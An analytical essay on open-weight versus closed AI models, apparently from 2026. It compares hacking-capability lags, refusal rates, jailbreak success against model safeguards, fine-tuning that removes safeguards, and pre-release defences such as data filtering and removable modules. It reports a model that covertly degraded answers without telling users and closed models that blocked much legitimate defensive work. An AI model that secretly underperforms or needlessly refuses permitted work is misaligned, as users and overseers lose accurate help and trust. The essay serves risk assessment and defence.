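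Cost can favour open weights because the user pays only for computing power. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia and others, 2026), a letter of 24 July signed by 25 companies and organisations, recommends keeping the most powerful models for the hardest problems and using smaller, specialised ones elsewhere. Fine-tuning makes this practical. If a company sorts thousands of insurance claims a day, a small model trained on its past claims might do the job as well as a larger general-purpose one for much less. The saving depends on volume, since rented or purchased hardware costs money even when it is idle. Hugging Face's staff found the closed models slower and more expensive as well as restrictive. One reader of the disclosure asked whether smaller firms could afford the hardware to do the same. Another replied that four compact machines would be enough, but nobody in the discussion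 had tested this.

Another worry is relying on a single supplier, whose model can be shut down, whereas a downloaded copy keeps giving the same answers. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. The government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and before ten that evening, requests to the model returned errors. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* describes the resulting doubts about relying on American AI. Analysts at the research firm Forrester said more broadly that organisations increasingly depend on other people's safety controls and policy decisions.

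That stability is also useful for research. Fable 5 initially had a safeguard that deliberately weakened its answers to requests classified as frontier AI development, without notifying users. Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document, apologised within two days of the release and promised to make such interventions visible. A researcher comparing models during those days could have mistaken the safeguard's effect for the model's ability. Some research also requires access to the weights, such as studying a model's internal workings or testing whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning.

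Government agencies share most of these motives and often have stricter rules about where data may go. An agency that fine-tuned a model on classified documents would need to keep both the documents and the resulting model on approved machines. Palantir, which supplies software to the US military and intelligence services, signed the July letter, as did Nvidia. The signatories point out that the military and federal agencies already depend on open-source software for critical missions, and they present control over one's own data as a main advantage of open weights. Both companies gain if agencies accept this argument, but agencies do need to control their data. Scale AI has used an open-weight model, Llama 3, in a tool for government users.

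Most of these users would be doing work that Anthropic or OpenAI permits, and none is trying to evade a usage policy. Many companies will use a closed model for some tasks and their own model for others. But a provider that wrongly blocks lawful requests gives people another reason to switch to models it can't monitor.

### Whether broad access favours defenders

The July letter appeared while American officials were reportedly considering banning companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Its signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose prohibition, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They also argue that open models let many teams look for weaknesses and fix them, whereas a few closed models would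 become single points of failure.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days. He denied that his company had ever sought a ban on open-weight models, called those without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed with the letter's points about access, competition and customer control. He disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more.

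For example, he worries that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, and he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. Giving the same model to the attacker and to a vaccine laboratory would not make them equal, because the laboratory would still have to run trials, manufacture doses and distribute them.

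Amodei attributes a stronger claim to the letter than it contains. The signatories argue that open models help defenders, but never quite say that they help defenders more than attackers. Their case against restrictions depends on something like this stronger claim, because helping a thousand security teams a little would not justify a release that also helped a few attackers enormously.

The signatories' reasoning fits software much better than biology. A company that finds a flaw in its code can often fix it within days and send the fix to every customer. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI reported the flaw its models had used to reach the internet, and the software's maker fixed it. Even in software, defenders' advantage is uncertain, because many organisations install fixes late and an attacker needs only one way in. Most of the agent's 17,600 actions failed, but it tried new ones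 so quickly that it got in anyway. Biology has no equivalent of a software update, but Amodei's scenario depends on what future models "may be able" to do, and he offers no measurement of how much a model would help someone who lacks laboratory skills.

Hugging Face had written that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", but David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, cited the incident as proof that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle freely. Sacks has a point where a freely available model is just as capable, because a safeguard on the closed model then hinders defenders and barely slows anyone else. If the closed model is clearly stronger, though, the safeguard still keeps some capability from attackers.

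### Interests and evidence

Nearly everyone in this argument has money at stake. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, opposed restrictions on them before the intrusion provided an example in support of his position. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Meta and Mistral develop them, and Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in companies that build on them. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with free ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies but denies that this is his goal. His opposition to a ban supports that denial, though he favours tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against large-scale distillation, which would also slow some of Anthropic's competitors. These interests are a reason to check the claims on both sides, but they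 don't show that either side is wrong.

Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle the question. Such tests usually measure what a model can do, such as whether it can write a working exploit, but that ability can help both sides, because defenders also need to know which flaws are exploitable. To compare the two sides, researchers would have to give attackers and defenders of similar skill the same model, repeat the exercise without it, and measure how much the model sped up the attackers' break-ins and the defenders' detection and repair. Both sides should have their existing tools in each run, because a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what is already possible. In biology, a fair test would have to count the time needed to produce and distribute a countermeasure as well as to design it.

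Providers could supply part of the evidence now by publishing how often their filters block verified defenders and how often people they later ban for hacking got past those filters. Records of real attacks would also help, but they make open models look less misused than they are, because misuse of a self-hosted model is much less likely to be discovered.

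## GLM-5.2, and how long the safeguards on closed models protect

When closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests, its staff switched to GLM-5.2 and finished the work. An attacker whose requests are refused can also switch, if the open model is good enough. The safeguards on closed models therefore protect the public partly to the extent that open models are less capable. In the summer of 2026, two government institutes measured this gap in hacking ability and got similar results.

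### How far behind GLM-5.2 was

In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the open-weight models then most likely to be the best at hacking, and looked for closed models that performed about as well.

Part of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. A technically minded person with little security experience could typically solve 18 of them, while eight required ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

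AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step, then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. The headline estimate of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek, whose lag on this test was probably longer.

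The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. A model may also stall because it can't sustain a long plan, even if it knows how to hack. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how either model would do against a well-guarded company. The testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so they may have slightly underestimated them. In internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

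The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, finished its own assessment on 8 July. It also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, but rated its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. By this account, the model was four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, placed the model in the same range as these closed models but found it less reliable. GLM-5.2 often got through the early stages of an attack, but it solved nothing in either of Irregular's two suites of long tasks.

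For AI in general, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four months on average, using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as caught up if it comes out ahead in only 5 per cent of the statistical resamples. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. Epoch thinks it may still have understated the lag, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and because the leading companies don't always release their best models.

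Epoch AI later estimated the gap for hacking alone. Its research summary page, *Open-weight models*, puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, 6 to 7 months behind the closed models.

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | What was measured | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
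| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network attack | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | Probably over 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | Overall ability | Varies by day | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
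| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | Not named | 6 to 7 months |

### How often GLM-5.2 refused

The French non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology and reportedly recorded no refusals. The Next Web summed up the state of open models in its headline, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI's results were somewhat more mixed. It found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed the model to help develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, which suggests that they did block some. Both findings can be true, because refusal rates depend heavily on which questions testers ask and how they word them.

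Closed models also vary widely in how often they refuse dangerous requests. *BioTIER* (2026) tested whether 52 models would refuse high-risk biology requests. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4 per cent. But two other Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and the older Sonnet 4, refused only 41.1 and 28.1 per cent of the time. *BioTIER* attributes this to Anthropic concentrating its strongest measures on its most capable models. That is sensible if weaker models can't help much with dangerous biology, but it means that a closed model isn't necessarily well guarded.

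A refusal rate describes the model as its developer published it, so the rate matters mainly for people who use GLM-5.2 unaltered, through an app or an inference host.

### Who lacks an equally capable alternative

A safeguard on a closed model stops only people who lack an equally capable alternative. Open-weight models reach the same capability after a lag, so the safeguard delays misuse but does not end it. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, drew a similar conclusion about Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos models. That week the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had called on organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Uren took this as a sign that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep such capabilities from malicious users.

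Safeguards on closed models can stop casual users even when an open model would answer them. Someone who asks a chatbot for something harmful on impulse may give up after a refusal, or may never have heard of the open model. However, finding one takes less effort than it used to, since some websites offer altered models that need no installation. People who insist on running a model at home have to wait longer than the lag between the best closed and open models suggests. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best AI within a year.

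Organised groups fit the claim much better. CopyCop's operators kept publishing after they switched to Llama, though their articles got messier, so it was not quite an equal substitute. Such groups don't always switch, and a safeguard can still catch those that don't. Anthropic's threat reports describe criminals and suspected spies who used Claude even though they could have downloaded another model, presumably because Claude was better or easier to use.

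A state with its own AI industry hardly needs the closed model. Chinese military researchers used Llama in 2024 and quickly adopted DeepSeek's models in 2025. A Chinese or American agency might also get access to a domestic model before its developer publishes it, and the public lag would then overstate the agency's wait. Safeguards on foreign services could still deny such an agency the best model for some months, or expose an operation that used those services carelessly.

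### Whether open models reach the same capability

The claim that open models catch up is based on a pattern that has held well so far, but it is less certain that they will match the unusually large advances of spring 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview that April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. AISI called the two models some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen and warned that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open models would make similar jumps.

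In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post from Anthropic on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. This was about five months after Mythos Preview, within the range of 4 to 7 months.

But models described as "like" each other can still differ considerably in skill. If Epoch AI counts its 6 to 7 months back from August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the model matched closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it sells a competing model with safeguards. GLM-5.3 most likely crossed the same threshold as Mythos Preview without being as good.

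How much that difference matters depends on the attacker. A model that succeeds one time in five is still useful to a group that can run it many times and employs people who can complete its partial work. A beginner would not know which attempt had worked or what to fix. States can spend the most on closing the gap, for instance by fine-tuning the model on their own records of past operations.

### A worked example

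Suppose a company releases a closed model that can carry out a new kind of cyberattack, and an equally capable open-weight model follows L months later. Over the first T months, the closed model is the only source of that capability for L/T of the time. Over 24 months, that share is 17 per cent (4/24) for a four-month lag and 29 per cent (7/24) for a seven-month lag. For the rest of the two years, an attacker blocked by the closed model's safeguards could use the open model.

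The result depends a good deal on the choice of 24 months, because the same delay is a smaller share of a longer period. The shares would be 33 and 58 per cent over the first 12 months, and 7 and 12 per cent over five years.

These are shares of time, and the share of attacks prevented could be quite different. Suppose that half of all would-be attackers would never switch to an open model, that the safeguard always works and that attempts are spread evenly over the two years. The safeguard then stops that half for the full two years and the other half only during the lag, which comes to 0.5 + 0.5 × L/T, or between 58 and 65 per cent of attempts. The one-half figure is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one, yet it affects the result more than whether the lag is four or seven months. Criminals may also take time to adopt a new tool, and if few of them try in the first months,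 the safeguard prevents a smaller share than the formula implies.

The example follows a single capability, but closed models keep improving while open models catch up. As long as the lag lasts, only guarded models will have the newest capabilities. An open model that matches January's closed model in June does not give attackers the capabilities that closed models have gained since January.

### Why the estimate applies only to hacking

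The range of 17 to 29 per cent cannot be extended to biology, fraud or propaganda, because AISI tested only hacking and cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. The measurements that exist for other capabilities give different results. CAISI found GLM-5.2 further behind in general than in hacking. Epoch AI found that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of interpreting photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly.

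For some kinds of misuse, the lag hardly matters because old models are good enough. CopyCop needed a model that could rewrite news articles. Open models could do that years ago, so holding back a better closed model would not have denied the network anything it needed.

In biology the lag could be longer or shorter than in hacking. Developers can leave dangerous biology out of a model's training data, but this is harder to do for hacking because much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming. The lag in published test scores would also be a poor guide to the lag in harm. A hacking test can have the model attack a computer and check whether the attack works, which resembles real hacking. Biology tests mostly consist of questions, while making a weapon would require materials, equipment and laboratory skill. SaferAI's zero refusals and the low rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 in *BioTIER* show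 that some open models will answer, but not how useful the answers would be.

### Cost, circumvention and a lag that may widen

AISI's cost estimates suggest that attackers willing to rent could afford to run a large open-weight model, even though the hardware is expensive. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Cost keeps many people from running the largest models at home, but it would not stop an organised group. It may, however, push attackers towards inference hosts, where some controls remain.

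People also get round the safeguards on closed models, so the difference between open and closed models is smaller than it looks. If a safeguard stops only 60 per cent of would-be attackers while they have no open alternative, and everyone switches once there is one, the share it stops over two years falls from between 17 and 29 per cent to between 10 and 18 per cent.

The available tests nevertheless suggest that closed models are still better protected. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time and never worked on the guarded Claude models. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and a skilled attacker would try more than simple techniques. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of security requests that range from harmless to risky, three open-weight models had the highest success rates on the risky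 tasks, at 59.3 to 63.6 per cent. Of the 5,614 refusals recorded for closed models, 99.5 per cent came from the provider's filters or from an automatic switch to another model, and self-hosting removes both.

This protection also hinders defenders. In the same benchmark, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 complied with only 37.6 per cent of the safe requests, the lowest rate of any model. It succeeded on 78.1 per cent of the requests it complied with, so its filters blocked a lot of useful work.

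The lag may also widen, which would make safeguards on closed models more valuable. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 gives some reason to expect this. It scored 32 per cent in CAISI's evaluation on ExploitBench, a test based on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. It beat GLM-5.2, but the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder. However, these scores don't measure the lag in months, and a later open model might close the gap quickly.

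Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones have moved in different directions. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, while Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly, from three months to four. Epoch's figure of 6–7 months for GLM-5.3 is longer than AISI's best result for GLM-5.2, but this doesn't show a trend because the two organisations use different tests. If the lag grew to a year, the closed model would be the only source of its capabilities for half of the first 24 months. That would still only delay misuse, unless developers stopped publishing the weights of models above a certain capability.

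### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

The same comparison with existing alternatives can help judge whether a developer should release an open model. A release's marginal risk is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it. If criminals can already get the same help from another model, a textbook or a hired expert, the release adds little risk, even if the model is quite dangerous.

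How much GLM-5.2 added depends on what counts as already available. It was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, and it gave that ability to people whom the filters and monitoring on Opus 4.6 had stopped. A comparison of raw ability would miss this difference and suggest that GLM-5.2 added almost nothing. A fair baseline would count closed models only to the extent that attackers can misuse them. It should also include older open models, which were less capable than GLM-5.2 but had no enforceable safeguards.

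A released model becomes part of the baseline for assessing the next one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam's effect on the risks from biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control as "Limited". Beam's developers compared it with a dozen open models, including GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and also drew on outside evaluations. Beam would have looked riskier a year earlier, when none of those three models existed.

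This is partly correct, since a developer can't take back what others have released, but many small increases in risk can add up. If ten releases each raise the expected harm by 5 per cent over the one before, the total rises by 63 per cent (1.05 to the tenth power is about 1.63), and every developer can truthfully describe its own contribution as small. A regulator could address this by comparing each release with the models available on a fixed date as well as with the latest models. The first comparison would show how much the total risk had changed since that date, and the second would show how much each release had added.

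Better defences lower the baseline risk. For example, a model that can exploit a flaw adds no risk from that flaw once everyone has fixed it.

### What defenders can do with the delay

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the time between when a capability first appears and when almost everyone has it an "adaptation buffer". She argues that society can use this time to prepare, since it probably can't prevent the spread for good. AISI similarly describes the lag in hacking as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models.

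Anthropic tried to use the period after Mythos Preview this way. Defenders with early access through Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. That is a substantial head start, though it is unclear from this count how many of the vulnerabilities the software's makers had fixed by the time GLM-5.3 arrived.

Fixing a flaw can temporarily help attackers. Open-source developers often publish corrected code before the update reaches users, and anyone can compare the old and new versions to find the weakness. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases before users had received the updates. Each cost roughly $1,000. Defenders who spend the whole delay looking for flaws may therefore be using it badly. They should spend some of it getting fixes to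 users faster and making updates automatic.

Organisations without early access can also prepare. AISI points to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which has encouraged them to invest in basic security and AI-assisted defence. Basic measures, such as separating internal systems and checking for unusual logins, don't depend on knowing which model an attacker will use. They suit a hospital or small company much better than a programme for testing advanced models would.

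An open-weight developer can lengthen the delay a little on its own. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic later reported high success rates against those controls, which suggests that two weeks were not enough. The pause might have done more good if Z.ai had used it to give defenders early access, because their fixes would remain useful after someone removed the safeguards.

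In biology, one of the most practical measures is screening orders for synthetic DNA. A company that makes DNA can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This works whichever model the customer used, and even if they used none. It works well only if nearly all suppliers take part, because otherwise a refused customer can go elsewhere. Suppliers also have to keep improving their checks as models improve. One of the Beam developers' tests is called "Screening Evasion", which suggests that they take seriously the possibility that a model could help someone get past such controls.

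Four to seven months is enough time to fix many software flaws, but little time to bring DNA suppliers in many countries under common rules. The lag in biology may not be the same as in hacking, so governments would do better to start on DNA screening before a model makes it urgent.

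## OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Deep Ignorance models, and what developers can do before release

The developer of an open-weight model can support outside defences, such as software fixes and DNA screening, by making the model less dangerous, but mostly before releasing it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company cannot add protections or revoke access after release.

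Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard inside a published model, so a developer can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning slow and expensive. Safeguards added at the end of training do this poorly, since a few dozen training examples can undo the current ones within minutes, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Its researchers have more confidence in audits in which the tester can alter the model, and in careful selection of the training data. In August 2025, OpenAI published such an audit of its own model, gpt-oss, and a separate group published the Deep Ignorance models, which were trained on filtered data.

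### Testing gpt-oss as a hostile modifier might leave it

Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) objected that a determined attacker would change the model first. They studied how dangerous such an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the company's two new open models. They assumed the attacker had machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not have trained a comparable model from scratch.

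The researchers measured danger against the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules on dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. The study covered biology and cybersecurity but left out the framework's third category, AI self-improvement, because the researchers thought gpt-oss was far from the High level in that category and that a little fine-tuning would not change this.

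OpenAI trained private copies of gpt-oss to stop refusing and to do as well as possible in each field. It compared the copies with o3, a leading closed model that it had rated below High. In biology, it also compared them with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The biology copy scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On four further tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It was good at answering written questions but remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although OpenAI had given it extra training on that task.

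The extra training did little to improve the copy's cybersecurity skills. Its score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and on simulated networks every model scored zero unless it received hints. Removing refusals made no difference because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

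OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. The company also decided that a release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. These findings contributed to its decision to publish gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, though Wallace and colleagues did not treat test scores as sufficient grounds for a release. Their conclusions were also a little more cautious than those in the model card. They found that the altered model was generally the most capable open model in biology, and accepted that the release "may contribute a small amount" of new capability.

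### What the test could have missed

OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the rival open models, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much risk gpt-oss added. That makes the finding of low marginal risk more convincing. It doesn't settle whether the total risk was acceptable, and Wallace and colleagues warn that small increases over a series of releases could add up to the High threshold.

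The result also depends on how much capability the testers could draw out of the model in August 2025. They had fairly little specialist training data, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools and did not try training the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Someone with better methods might draw more capability out of the same weights a year later, when OpenAI could no longer tighten the safeguards.

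This weakness may matter less once better open models are released. An attacker looking for help with hacking in the summer of 2026 had little reason to spend a million dollars improving gpt-oss when GLM-5.2 was free and much more capable. The danger is greatest for a model that remains the best open model for a long time, because attackers then have time and reason to improve it.

OpenAI invited outside assessors to check its methods and results, but did not ask them to repeat the fine-tuning, which it considered too resource-intensive. One assessor, the AI evaluation organisation METR (2025), made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reported adopting nine. Recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account, though METR reports that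 this did not change its conclusions.

METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had never published clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them, so outsiders can't tell how close gpt-oss came. METR thought one evaluation, on mistakes in laboratory procedures, might decide whether a model counted as High, because the older o3 was already near the threshold and had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology evaluations.

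OpenAI's scenario also excluded some people who might plausibly modify the model. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. Someone else could misuse that version without the start-up's money or skill. This is a realistic way for a dangerous capability to spread, because many modified models on sharing sites build on other modified models. Testing before the original release can't cover every later version.

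### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Testing a model can give a developer reason not to publish it, but doesn't make the model safer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model that was safer to publish because it had never learned certain things. A model trained not to reveal knowledge still has it, and a little fine-tuning can make the model reveal it. If the model never learned it, an attacker has to find suitable material and train the model on it.

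The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit that develops open models. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one on the full data and others on versions without documents on biology relevant to weapons.

Their filter first checked every document for terms from a list and kept those with fewer than two, which made up more than 90 per cent of the total. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, could then examine the rest and remove only those it classified as risky. This would keep a harmless article that mentions pathogens several times. The whole process used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second check and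 removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8 per cent of the main training data.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score well above chance on this test without any knowledge of biology, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, while guessing among the four options should score 25. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that never presented the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

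They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific text about the same subjects. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles also failed to restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid the safeguards added to the other models. Filtering therefore helps well-meaning modifiers, who might otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

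Filtering caused no measurable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense or reading. However, the models were weak for their size even without filtering. The filters also removed a good deal of harmless science, and losing that material might harm a stronger model in ways that standard tests would not detect.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than the one Stephen Casper, one of the lead researchers, made in the University of Oxford's announcement (2025). He said the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. As O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, 305 million tokens is not a large amount, and each attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. They expect good data to be the real obstacle, since creating the WMDP material cost more than $200,000 and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. The difficulty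 of getting data might stop a small group, but probably not a state laboratory with its own records.

### Information supplied after training

A model trained without certain knowledge can still use that knowledge when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. One of the safeguards added after training prevented this, and it also made the filtered models harder to attack in other ways. But none of the defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

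This is a serious limit for newer models, which can search the web. In the gpt-oss study, web browsing and the loss of refusals accounted for most of the improvement in biology, and filtering the training data does little about either. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a passage is easy to find, a person could read it without a model. That is true of a single fact, but a capable model might also find and combine a dozen papers, or explain them to someone who could not follow them. Multiple-choice tests of 6.9-billion-parameter models are weak evidence of how much that would help.

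The researchers also tried to mislead the models by adding false information about dangerous biology to their training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the false texts still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

Filtering training data works best when a capability depends on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Much of the biology that worries governments depends on such facts. A model can write letters, summarise contracts and help with school biology without being trained on specialist papers about how viruses become more transmissible. Some users, such as vaccine researchers, lose out because they need part of the same knowledge, but most people would never notice its absence.

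Hacking depends much more on ordinary programming. To repair a program that lets a stranger read other people's files, a programmer has to understand how the stranger gets in. A model that can explain the repair can usually explain the break-in too. A developer could remove collections of attack code and hacking tutorials, but the model would still learn from millions of ordinary programs how software works and fails. Removing those programs too would ruin the model as a coding assistant, and coding is one of the main reasons people want such a model. Casper and colleagues still consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive skills.

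The gpt-oss results give another reason for doubt. The model failed at hacking largely because it stopped too early and used its tools poorly. Developers are trying to fix these faults to make models more useful, and filtering dangerous documents out of the training data would not prevent those improvements. As models get better at long tasks, they will probably get better at hacking too.

Filtering training data also does little to prevent bad behaviour that requires no special knowledge. Models trained without toxic text can still produce insults, and some resist misuse less well than models trained on it. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that removing a whole scientific field can create a durable safeguard, but removing a niche topic within a field does not, perhaps because a model can infer the missing information from related material.

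### Removable modules

Ordinary data filtering produces one model with a fixed set of gaps in its knowledge. A developer that also wants to offer a full version to vetted virologists has to train a second model, which is extremely expensive for the largest models. In July 2026, researchers at AE Studio, an American technology company, and Anthropic proposed a way to get both versions from a single training run. Their method, described in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model.

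When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, but the rest of the model learns from it only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can later delete while losing little else. In the main experiment, the rest of the model learned from about half of the sensitive batches, because freezing it completely would have made the model worse at the subject when the module was switched on. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies this by describing the rest of the model as frozen while the module learns.

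The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one training run yields 16 versions. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering did, with almost no effect on general performance.

Roland and colleagues scored each version against an ordinary model trained on all the data. A score of 0.6 means the version predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary model did after 60 per cent of its training. A low score therefore does not mean complete ignorance, partly because general knowledge of language helps with any subject. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, a topic the researchers removed scored 0.61 with modules and 0.65 with filtering, while a topic they kept scored 0.99 with both.

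Modules did clearly better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half the training data. The average score on forgotten subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering (lower is better). Filtering missed the unlabelled virology papers, so the whole model learned from them. In the modular model, much of the knowledge from those papers still ended up in the virology module. This could be the method's most useful property, because labelling trillions of words will always involve mistakes.

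Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing a model's weights, and Dario Amodei mentioned the research as promising in Anthropic's July statement on open-weight models. A developer that wants only a public version wouldn't save any training runs this way, since ordinary filtering also takes just one. Modules make more sense for a company that wants to publish a restricted model and sell the full one to approved customers. It would have to guard the deleted modules, because anyone who stole them could probably put them back into the public model.

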